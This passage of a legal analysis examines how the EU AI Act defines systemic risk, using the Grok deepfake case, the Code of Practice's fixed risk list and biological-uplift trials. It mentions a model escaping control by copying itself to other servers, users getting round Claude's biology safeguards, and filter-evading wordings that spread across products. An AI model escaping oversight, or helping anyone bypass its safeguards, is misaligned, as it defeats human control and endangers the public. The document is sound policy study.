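| "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | "actual or foreseeable negative effects" (Article 34(1)) | One word added |
| "public health", "public security", "fundamental rights" | The same three terms (Article 34(1)) | Identical |
| "society as a whole" | "societal risks" (recital 76) | Loose |
| "propagated at scale" | "rapid and wide dissemination" (Article 34(2)) | Similar idea, different words |
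| "across the value chain" | None | No |

The middle of the definition very probably came from the DSA. The two texts share a distinctive phrase about negative effects, three protected interests and an identical expression about reach, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Recital 110 of the AI Act is further evidence, since it mentions the "dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" and negative effects on democratic processes, which correspond to the first and third areas in the DSA's list.

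The DSA names gender-based violence and the protection of minors, but Article 3(65) of the AI Act covers them only through broader terms such as fundamental rights. Lawmakers also added "reasonably" before "foreseeable", which seems to make the AI Act slightly less demanding, since a provider need not assess effects that only an unusually imaginative person would foresee.

The beginning and the end of the definition have a different origin. Hacker and colleagues observe that the DSA, unlike the AI Act, applies without a comparison to "the most advanced" platforms, and they consider it better protected against technical change for this reason. "Value chain" is part of the AI Act's own vocabulary. The heading of Article 25, for example, refers to responsibilities "along the AI value chain", and the article divides duties among companies that supply, modify and sell AI systems. The term would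 not normally describe a social network's users, who post to each other.

### From "disseminate" to "propagated"

The negotiations support this division. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. On 9 December 2023, just after negotiators reached a political agreement, the Council announced a stricter regime for "high impact" foundation models, as the most capable general-purpose models were then called. Its press release described them as models that "can disseminate systemic risks along the value chain". The verb recalls the DSA, which regulates the dissemination of illegal content, while the value chain comes from the AI Act. In this early wording the risks plainly spread, as they do in the French version of the final definition. This counts somewhat against the German version, in which the impacts spread.

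The compromise text of January 2024 defined a "systemic risk at Union level", an expression that Article 55 still uses. Like the final definition, it required that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". But it required the risk to have both a significant impact because of its reach and actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects, whereas the final text joins the two with "or".

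This small change may explain much of the difficulty with the propagation requirement. Under the January wording, a model with forty customers could hardly have posed a systemic risk, because wide reach was a condition. The words about propagation would have fitted that version, since a dangerous capability in a widely used model can spread to many products and users. The "or" allowed models with few users to qualify if their foreseeable effects are bad enough, but nobody adjusted the end of the sentence. The requirement that harm spread "at scale" fits poorly with such models, and it could be left over from an earlier draft.

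A provider with few customers might argue that lawmakers never meant to drop the reach condition, because the change came after the political agreement, when the institutions' lawyers and linguists normally tidy a text without altering its substance. The argument has some merit but would probably fail, because Parliament and the Council adopted the version with "or", and a court would need a very good reason to read it as "and".

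Hacker and colleagues compare the two laws at length but don't quote a negotiator who named the DSA as a model, so the case for borrowing rests on the wording, which doesn't prove it. The wording is good evidence that lawmakers borrowed the list of harms and the reference to reach. For the propagation requirement, it suggests at most a shared idea, that harm is worse when something spreads it widely, which lawmakers adapted to a different industry.

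### Pictures that travel and models that travel

The adaptation matters because, in the terms of Hacker and colleagues, platform posts spread horizontally and AI models spread vertically. Suppose someone posts a forged photograph of a politician. Friends share it, the recommendation algorithm shows it to strangers, and after a day three million users of the same service have seen it. Now suppose a model's provider fails to stop the model from producing such forgeries, and eighty companies build it into their photo apps. The source of the pictures spreads, rather than a single picture, and each step requires a company to adopt the model. Most of the forgeries might never leave the phones on which people made them.

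When a platform installs a model inside its own service, both kinds of spread occur together. X has done this with Grok in various ways since 2024, according to IT-Online's account of the Commission's press release. The same business develops Grok and provides X. Shortly before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button that let users edit any picture on the platform. According to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, some users removed the clothes from pictures of real people who had not consented. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that this took only a photograph and a few words, and that users made pictures of undressed children, some in sexualised positions and some showing physical harm.

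The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group. LexisNexis reports the group's estimate that Grok produced three million sexualised images of women and children within days. Vergnolle links to the group's research for at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, or roughly one in 130. Both figures require some caution, the first because it is an estimate and the second because whether a picture counts as abuse material is a legal question. The Commission says only that the content "may amount to" such material. But even if the true totals were a tenth of these, Grok would have produced 300,000 sexualised images, more than 2,000 of them showing children.

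The Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main questions. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the systemic risks of adding Grok to the platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. The other is whether X carried out a special risk assessment before introducing functions with a critical impact on its risks, and sent the report to the Commission. The Commission added that the risks "seem to have materialised". If proven, these failures would infringe Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the DSA, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

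By early December 2026 the Grok case had not produced a fine. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* lists only three companies that the Commission has fined under the DSA: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). The fine against X dates from December 2025 and concerns deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's corrective measures, which closed the dispute about those older infringements (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026) but did not approve anything X had done about Grok.

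### Would the images count under the AI Act?

The harm spread because every repost showed a manipulated picture to more people, and the victim could not recall the copies. The capability spread too, because the button gave it to people who would never have looked for a specialised tool. But most of this spread was horizontal. The value chain ran only from Grok's developer to X, which is the same business, and then to the person who pressed the button. Someone who insists on vertical spread would count the other companies that had built Grok's image function into their products, not the people who saw the pictures.

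That strict view seems wrong for a service of this size. A value chain can include many companies or one company with an enormous number of users, and "at scale" does not specify which to count. A capability available to a large share of X's users has reached more people than it would through a hundred small apps. If broad access is enough, the Grok images can satisfy the propagation requirement even if the reposts are not counted.

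The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is a greater obstacle, since older image models can make fake nude pictures too. On the level reading, a provider has to ask how much *more* harm the most advanced models cause. Some invented numbers show how that increase could be small even when the total harm is large. Suppose people use specialised websites to make 10,000 such pictures a week. A platform then adds an editing button that runs on a frontier model, and the weekly total rises to a million. With a model two years older, the total would have been 900,000. The button and the platform's audience account for 890,000 of the additional pictures, and the better model for 100,000. Compared with the older model in the same product, the frontier model increases the harm by about 11%, which is hard to call significant.

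A provider's critics could reply that newer models have removed the need for skill. If older tools needed careful settings and often produced obvious fakes, while a new model needs one plain sentence and produces realistic results, the difference might be much larger than 11%. Only tests that compare models under the same conditions could settle this. The number of images on X cannot, because it combines the effects of the model, the button and the audience. Hacker and colleagues themselves call Grok a "nearly perfect example" of a risk that arises when a company integrates a model into a platform. This describes the case well, but it attributes the danger to the combination of model and platform, whereas the definition in Article 3(65) is based on the model's capabilities.

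It also matters which model generated the pictures, because Article 55 applies to models and a chatbot can pass an image request to a separate one. If that image model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, the legal presumption does not cover it, even if the chatbot's text model is far above the threshold. The Commission could still designate the image model, but until then its provider would have no duty under Article 55 to look for systemic risks in it.

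Even a risk that met every part of the definition might still fall under the DSA. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, when a very large platform's service includes a model, the corresponding AI Act duties should be presumed to "be fulfilled", because the platform already has to manage systemic risks under the DSA. This presumption does not hold if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. In *AI Act and DSA*, Karathanasis (2025) regards this exception as crucial. He argues that the DSA does not fully deal with dangers inherent in a model, such as harmful abilities or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). On that view, the AI Act would still cover Grok helping someone with a nerve agent in a private conversation, while the DSA would cover sexualised images in public posts.

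This division of labour has a weakness in the case of the images. The presumption makes sense if the platform has assessed what the model might do, but the Commission is investigating whether X did so. If X did not, the AI Act would be relying on an assessment that nobody made. Hacker and colleagues accept the DSA's priority only if platforms assess the risks from the model and the platform together, including dangers that neither would create alone. They also report that the Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act would have strengthened this priority and left the Commission's DSA team to carry out advance investigations of services that combine a model and a platform.

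### A ban that ignores size and capability

The member states and the European Parliament dealt with the images more directly, by adding a ban to a revision of the AI Act that was already under way. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* describes it as covering AI tools that generate or alter sexually explicit images so that they appear to show an identifiable real person who has not consented. It applies to both the AI systems and the apps that contain them. Antena 3 reports that companies may no longer put them on the market or into service in the EU, and that nobody may use them there.

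The ban does not require high-impact capabilities or harm at scale, the difficult parts of Article 3(65). It applies to a three-year-old model as much as to a new one, and a single picture is enough, even if nobody shares it. Commissioner Virkkunen said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough", Axadle reports. The DSA remains useful for addressing how people find the tools. The Commission has used it to ask Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools, because most people would come across them through app stores, search engines and social networks.

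Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another AI rule or only better enforcement of the ones it had. She has a good case for better enforcement on X, because the DSA already covered gender-based violence and illegal content, and more than ten months of investigation had not yet led to a penalty. But before December, neither the DSA's rules on systemic risk nor the AI Act's would have applied to a small nudification app with its own website, because it has far fewer than 45 million users and probably runs on an older model.

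## How the Code of Practice applies the definition

A provider has to know which dangers to test for before it releases a model, so it cannot wait for a court to decide what "propagated" refers to. The Code of Practice offers a method for identifying those dangers. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and one of its three chapters, on safety and security, deals with systemic risk. In that chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues split the definition in Article 3(65) into separate conditions and build a procedure around them.

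### A fixed list and a search

Measure 2.1 is the chapter's rule for identifying systemic risks. A provider must treat four dangers as systemic whatever its own analysis shows. It must also look for others, in three steps:

1. It lists the risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic, taking account of similar models, past incidents and near misses, and information from the AI Office.
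2. It analyses the nature and the sources of each risk on this list.
3. It decides on that basis which of them are systemic.

Appendix 1.1 sets out five types of risk for the initial list: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These are the protected interests listed in Article 3(65). The appendix also gives examples that the provider must draw on, including major accidents, environmental damage and non-consensual intimate images of the kind Grok produced.

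Appendix 1.2 covers the nature of a risk, and it separates what a systemic risk must have from what merely counts in favour. Three characteristics are essential. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it must have a significant impact on the Union market, and "said impact can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Six more are contributing characteristics:

- The risk increases with the model's capabilities.
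- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- Its impact is asymmetric, meaning that a few actors or events can cause harm out of proportion to their number.

Suppose a provider finds that its new model sometimes suggests wrong drug doses. This is a risk to public health, so it goes on the initial list. Its sources include the model's tendency to hallucinate and the number of people who use it, both mentioned in Appendix 1.3. The error could appear in every medical product that runs on the model, so the risk can propagate at scale across the value chain. But if older models make the same mistake more often, the risk is probably not specific to high-impact capabilities, and the provider may conclude that it is not systemic.

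For every risk a provider identifies as systemic, it has to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and compare the result with limits it set in advance. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider should release the model only if all these risks are acceptable.

### What the Code implies about "propagated"

The Code treats the impact as what must be capable of spreading, as the German text of the Act does but the French does not. Samwald and colleagues give no reason for this choice, and the Code officially exists only in English, so its wording is weak evidence of what the Act means.

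The division into essential and contributing characteristics is more informative, because it fits badly with the two narrowest readings of the propagation requirement, a cascade from company to company and wide existing use. The Code lists chain reactions as only a contributing characteristic, so a risk can be systemic without one, which would be impossible if "propagated" meant a chain reaction. A risk can also be systemic under the Code even if it does not grow with the number of users, so propagation cannot simply mean that many people already use the model.

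Asymmetric impact is compatible with propagation, because asymmetry concerns the cause of a harm and propagation concerns what happens afterwards. But if a few people do enormous damage that does not spread, the harm is asymmetric and still, on a literal reading, fails the essential condition of propagation.

### Four risks that are always systemic

Appendix 1.4 defines the four *specified* systemic risks:

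- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers".

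Each of the four risks can involve harm that spreads or harm that hardly does. A handful of attackers could cause a CBRN or cyber disaster, and one model could escape control. Even manipulation can have a single victim, if that person is powerful enough.

| Specified risk | Harm that spreads | Harm that stays in one place |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | A contagious virus | A nerve agent released in one building |
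| Loss of control | A model copies itself to other companies' servers | A model damages its provider's own laboratory |
| Cyber offence | Malicious code in an update that thousands of companies install | A sophisticated attack that disables one power plant |
| Harmful manipulation | Personalised lies to millions of voters | A chatbot talks one minister into a disastrous order |

The Code avoids the problem in the right-hand column by applying the three essential characteristics only when a provider searches for further risks. The four specified risks come under a separate point of Measure 2.1, which requires no analysis of their nature. Samwald and colleagues write that they drew up the list "considering the nature of systemic risks", but they do not show for any of the four how its impact would spread across the value chain.

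The Code's fixed list of risks is sound as a promise by the companies that sign, because a company may undertake to do more than the law demands. The list also lets companies test for weapons knowledge instead of arguing about the grammar of the definition. Recital 110 also gives the list good support, since it mentions lower barriers to weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control.

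The Code's list does not fully settle how to interpret the Act. A voluntary code cannot amend a law that Parliament and the Council adopted, and the Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code alone. If a nerve agent release in one building falls outside Article 3(65), its place on the list does not bring it within the definition. The Code also requires signatories to read Appendix 1, "in instances of doubt", in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. This rule can hardly remove a whole category that the list names, but a provider could use it to argue about a particular scenario.

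The best defence of the list is again that access spreads, since the Code describes the CBRN risk partly in terms of lower barriers. The Code's use of the word "impact" makes this argument harder. A lower barrier could itself count as an impact on public security, because governments and laboratories everywhere would have to take precautions, but most readers would take "impact" to mean the attack.

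### The list came before the requirement

The drafts of the Code make it unlikely that anyone first chose the four risks by asking whether they propagate. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December 2024 according to the European Commission, included the considerations that the experts had used to pick the risks on their list. Under the heading of Article 3(65), it reproduced every part of the definition except the final words about propagation. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, listed six unranked considerations and still left out propagation. The closest of the six was harm that cascades through "multiple layers of systems or of society".

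| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the most advanced capabilities | Consideration | Consideration | Essential |
| Significant impact | Consideration | Consideration | Essential |
| Propagation at scale | Absent | Absent | Essential |
| Chain reactions | Consideration | Consideration | Contributing |
| Asymmetric impact | Consideration | Consideration | Contributing |
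| Risks on the fixed list | Five | Four | Four |
| Discrimination | On the fixed list | Among "other types" of risk | Example for the provider's search |

The experts may have checked the four risks against the propagation requirement before July, but they didn't publish any such check. In a statement on the final text, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs instead call specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter, and they urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

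The wording of the four risks also changed. The second draft referred to "large-scale" manipulation, and the third required significant harm "on a large scale", but in the final text it is enough to target a few powerful people. The description of loss of control also no longer refers to large-scale threats. The experts made propagation at scale essential to the general test, but removed words about scale from two of the four risks to which that test does not apply.

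Another change fits the level reading of the specificity requirement, under which a danger counts if frontier models make it markedly greater. The third draft covered models that increase the potential impact of a CBRN attack, and the final text covers only those that increase it significantly.

### Discrimination and other harms to rights

The fifth risk in the second draft was large-scale illegal discrimination. In explaining it, the experts mentioned the use of a model to build applications, "potentially transferring illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems". This describes the spread of a flaw through the value chain better than anything in the four risks that stayed on the list. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration". The experts explained that they had narrowed the fixed list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities,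 and that other parts of the AI Act or other laws dealt better with some of the rest.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, is the most detailed criticism of this decision. CDT objects that a model must first qualify as one of the most advanced and that each risk must then be traced to the capabilities that set the model apart. CDT would rather look at scale, because an advanced model used in hundreds of applications amplifies old problems as well as new ones. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups complained that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis".

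The complaint about the double test applies more to the Act than to the Code, because the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are in Article 3(65) and the experts could not delete them. But CDT also argues that discrimination passes the test, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is the kind of evidence needed to meet the specificity requirement, although it concerns one form of bias and the wider evidence is mixed.

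CDT persuasively answers the claim that other laws fill the gap. For example, the Act requires a company that builds recruitment software on someone else's model to manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own product or by providing technical information. The company cannot retrain the model whose bias it inherits. The draft Code helped little, because it did not require the model's provider to tell the company what it had done to detect bias. If the software falls outside the high-risk categories, the duty to manage risks does not apply. The DSA covers the model only if its provider also runs a very large platform or search engine, as with Grok and X.

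Leaving a risk off the fixed list has practical consequences. CDT notes that the third draft required providers to define an unacceptable level for each listed risk, but not for other risks. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had identified.

Defenders of the final text can reply that providers can still identify these harms as systemic risks. Risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types in Appendix 1.1, and non-discrimination and privacy are among the examples a provider must consider when identifying risks. CSET also takes the chapter to mean that providers are expected to look beyond the four specified risks. The provider's report on its model must also document how it identified risks, so the AI Office can ask why discrimination was left out.

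This is right about the procedure, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage. A provider that finds bias in its model may still decide that the risk is not systemic. It has a commercial reason to do so, and the ambiguity of the terms makes that easier. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper in which Karathanasis asks, in the title, whether providers will exploit this ambiguity.

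The Code also treats the two kinds of harm unevenly. Discrimination can easily spread across the value chain, but it is hard to show that it is specific to the most advanced models. The danger from chemical weapons may well be specific to those models, but an attack may not spread. The Code does not require proof that CBRN risks meet the propagation condition, yet it requires discrimination to meet all three conditions. The severity of a weapons attack is a reasonable argument for this difference, but the argument has no basis in the wording of Article 3(65).

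The Code's drafters also added and later removed a specific reference to system-wide breakdowns. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models, commented in *EU AI Act* that the first draft missed risks such as the global outage that followed a failure at the security company CrowdStrike. The second draft told providers to consider "single points of failures" that arise when a whole system relies on a few models, much as banks might all rely on the same payment software. Appendix 1 of the final text omits the phrase and covers the problem only through its broader mention of critical sectors and infrastructure.

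### Thirteen categories from the same definition

A month before the second draft, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) published a much longer catalogue, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They searched three academic databases and selected 86 of the 1,781 documents they found. From these they derived 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of risk. They say they follow the definition in Article 3(65), which they quote in full.

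Five of their categories (control, security, warfare, democracy and information) overlap at least partly with the Code's four specified risks. The other eight are discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, irreversible change and the concentration of power. Appendix 1.1 lists most of these as examples for the provider's own search for risks. The Code treats irreversible change as a contributing characteristic, which seems a better place for it because many different harms can be permanent.

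The catalogue is wider because Uuk and colleagues take the definition to mean "large-scale societal risks". They do not ask whether a risk is specific to the most advanced models or whether it can spread across the value chain. Their search terms included "catastrophic risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact", so the result partly reflects what they looked for. They also do not judge how plausible any of the risks is. The comparison shows how much of the definition's narrowness comes from the two requirements they leave aside, not that the Code has overlooked eight systemic risks.

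They also conclude from the literature that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. The Code's list, however, includes risks such as a biological attack or a runaway model, which are closer to sudden events with an identifiable cause.

### Signatories and legal effect

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The 21 may not all be bound by this chapter, because signing it is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek is not on the list.

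The Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool on 1 August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards give them a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. The Code's own objectives also state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET therefore overstates the Code's effect when it writes that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity".

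Meta did not sign the Code, so it never promised to treat the four specified risks as systemic. In a dispute over a chemical weapon that harms people in one building, the Commission would therefore have to argue from Article 3(65) itself, including the words about propagation. The AI Office anticipated this difficulty in a note in the second draft, where it warned that all providers, not only signatories, need a uniform interpretation of systemic risk. It suggested that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines instead, but the list stayed in the Code.

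## One misuser: help with a biological weapon

The hardest case for the propagation requirement is one person or a small group using a model to get closer to a biological weapon. To act against a provider that has not signed the Code of Practice, the Commission would have to show that the most capable models make such an attack significantly more likely, and that some aspect of their help can spread at scale across the value chain. The first point depends on experiments, and the second on what "propagated" means.

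### What novices achieved with a model's help

Researchers call the extra ability a model gives someone *uplift*, and they usually measure it against what similar people can do with internet access alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 for five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading language models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

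The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial was too small to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. They calculate that, with so few successes in either group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

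They therefore made a second estimate after the trial, pooling the results of all five tasks. It suggests that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a reduction or a much larger increase. Participants with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit seems the most likely explanation, though both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

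A novice can fail because of poor technique or bad advice, and better models directly fix only the bad advice. To separate the two causes, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* For one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people in the model group had planned correctly but only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a workable plan, which raises the success rate at the bench to as much as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and the researchers report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

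This makes the trial less reassuring, but it doesn't show that novices with 2026 models would succeed. The 29 may already have been the more able participants, and good advice on one step is far from enough to finish a project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop many people before they started.

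Experiments using computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for some. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without models on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Most of the models were also used in the laboratory trial, so newer models cannot explain much of the difference between the studies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

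Researchers disagree about how much the need for physical work reduces the risk. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so relying on attackers' inexperience is a poor security strategy. The trial's low completion rates are some evidence against this, but the trial allowed only eight weeks of part-time work, and a patient attacker could take longer.

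### Anthropic's two thresholds

Companies have to decide on safeguards before this dispute is settled. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use *known* weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the very few experts a well-funded team would need to develop a *new* one.

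Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, although it finds this "difficult to say with full confidence". On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 the company considers notable. Anthropic concludes that the model falls short of CB-2 because it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch. The biology experts who tested it gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4.

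These are a company's judgements about its own product, and they rest partly on ratings from very few people. Three chemists rated the model's help with chemical weapons, and one gave it zero. The CB-1 label is a precaution, so it doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon with the model.

By October the lower threshold covered cheaper models too. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as CB-1 models, but not CB-2. Haiku 5.5 is a small model for high-volume work, and Anthropic says it is not at the frontier. Anthropic had still judged, with some uncertainty, that the older Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people without the necessary skills.

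If a small model can give CB-1 help, a provider could argue that the risk fails the specificity requirement because it is not specific to the most advanced models. On the level reading, the provider would still have to ask how much more likely an attack becomes with a frontier model than with a weaker one. No experiment has measured that directly. CB-2 help would be much easier to call specific to frontier models, but Anthropic says none of its models can give it.

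The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a comparison of roughly the right kind. A small number of novices wrote plans for a hypothetical biological weapon with help from either an early version of Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements that a workable one should contain, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The plans written with Beam scored lower than those written with Kimi K3.

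A provider could use such a result to argue that its release adds no danger. That would be fair if the older model were clearly weaker. But if two equally advanced models are compared only with each other, neither will appear to add any risk, and the comparisons will miss the danger from both while they remain on sale. The specificity requirement calls for a comparison with less advanced models, not with the nearest rival.

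### Contagion and shared safeguards

If the harm itself has to spread, most poisons could not qualify, but a contagious virus could, even though it spreads through people and not through the value chain. This distinction is an awkward basis for a provider's duties because the same model, sold to the same people, might help with either kind of weapon, and the provider cannot know in advance which one somebody will ask about. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold depends only on whether the damage could be catastrophic, not on whether it spreads.

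The phrase "propagated at scale across the value chain" better describes the spread of a flaw in a model's safeguards. A provider can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or it can add filters that check questions and answers. Anthropic uses the same automated filters for Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Customers can reach Opus 5 through Anthropic's chatbot, coding tool and programming interface, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A wording that gets past the filters might therefore work on all three models and in many products that other companies have built on them.

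The misuser needs only one such product, but anyone could exploit the weakness. Such a weakness is plausible, since 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting information of possible use for weapons, despite the models' safeguards. A shared filter also has an advantage, because the provider can repair it once for all the products that use it. The repair doesn't reach customers who have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

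The idea of a flaw explains less when a model never had a safeguard. The models in the laboratory trial answered dangerous questions because the researchers had arranged access without filters, and nothing malfunctioned. It would be perverse if a provider could escape the definition by building no safeguard. Calling the missing safeguard a defect adds little to saying that a dangerous capability is available to everyone who uses the model.

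### The arithmetic of access

The remaining possibility is that the value chain spreads *access* to the capability. A simple sum shows how this could turn one person's misuse into a risk of a different size:

**added successes = people with access × share who would try × added chance of success**

Suppose that one person in 10 million would try to build a biological weapon in a given year, and that a model raises each such person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Both figures are invented. The table applies them to three models that differ only in how many people can use them.

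| People with access | Expected attempts per year | Added successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |

The model adds one successful attack every ten years on average if it has a billion users, and one every ten million years if it has a thousand. The middle row could describe a model with 10,000 business customers that each serve a thousand people. The 10,000 figure comes from Annex XIII of the Act, which presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it (quoted in Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

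In every row, the attack would kill the same number of people, say 10,000, whether the attacker was one of a thousand users or one of a billion. Reach changes only the probability of an attack, but Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Expected deaths are 1,000 a year in the first row and 0.001 in the last. A provider that counts only the harm one misuser can do would miss this difference.

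The added chance of success is the least well-supported number in the calculation. The laboratory trial's estimate is a ratio, so the added chance depends on how likely success was without a model. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, another invented figure, multiplying it by 1.42 would add 0.0042 percentage points, about 1/24 of the 0.1 in the table. A billion users would then produce 0.0042 added successes a year.

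Building a weapon takes several steps, however, and a model could help with each of them. If there were five steps and the chance of success at each step rose by a factor of 1.42, independently of the others, the overall chance would rise almost sixfold. The added chance would be nearly 0.05 percentage points, more than eleven times the first result. The trial did not clearly show such compounding, since the pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, but it was too imprecise to rule it out.

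### Attackers who are not average users

The calculation also assumes that would-be attackers are spread evenly among users, so that cutting the number of users by 99% removes 99% of the attackers. But someone who has already decided to build a weapon will look for a model that helps, and may well be among its first thousand users. If they cannot get access, they may find a similar model elsewhere, in which case access to the first model would have added little.

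Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards of Mythos 5.1 only for individuals and organisations it has vetted. Good vetting should reduce the share of attackers among them to below one in 10 million. But vetted users often have training and laboratories, so the few who deceived the company could gain much more from the model's help than a novice would.

Some evidence suggests that skilled users deserve at least as much attention. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic published in September, of scientists using Claude for research that raised concerns. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, some users got around the restrictions after the system blocked their first requests. The outlet adds that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases don't prove that anyone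 wanted a weapon. It also reports that experts regard organisations with the necessary resources as the more immediate danger. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise.

For these actors, the number of users hardly matters. Suppose that 40 teams have the money and laboratories to develop a new weapon, that one in 20 would try in a given year, and that a CB-2 model would add five percentage points to each attempt's chance of success. Two teams would try, and the model would add 0.1 successes a year, the same as in the example with a billion novices. Selling the model to another 100 million people would change almost nothing, because the 40 teams would probably already have it. Such harm is asymmetric in the Code's sense, but asymmetry does not satisfy the Act's requirement that harm can be propagated at scale across the value chain.

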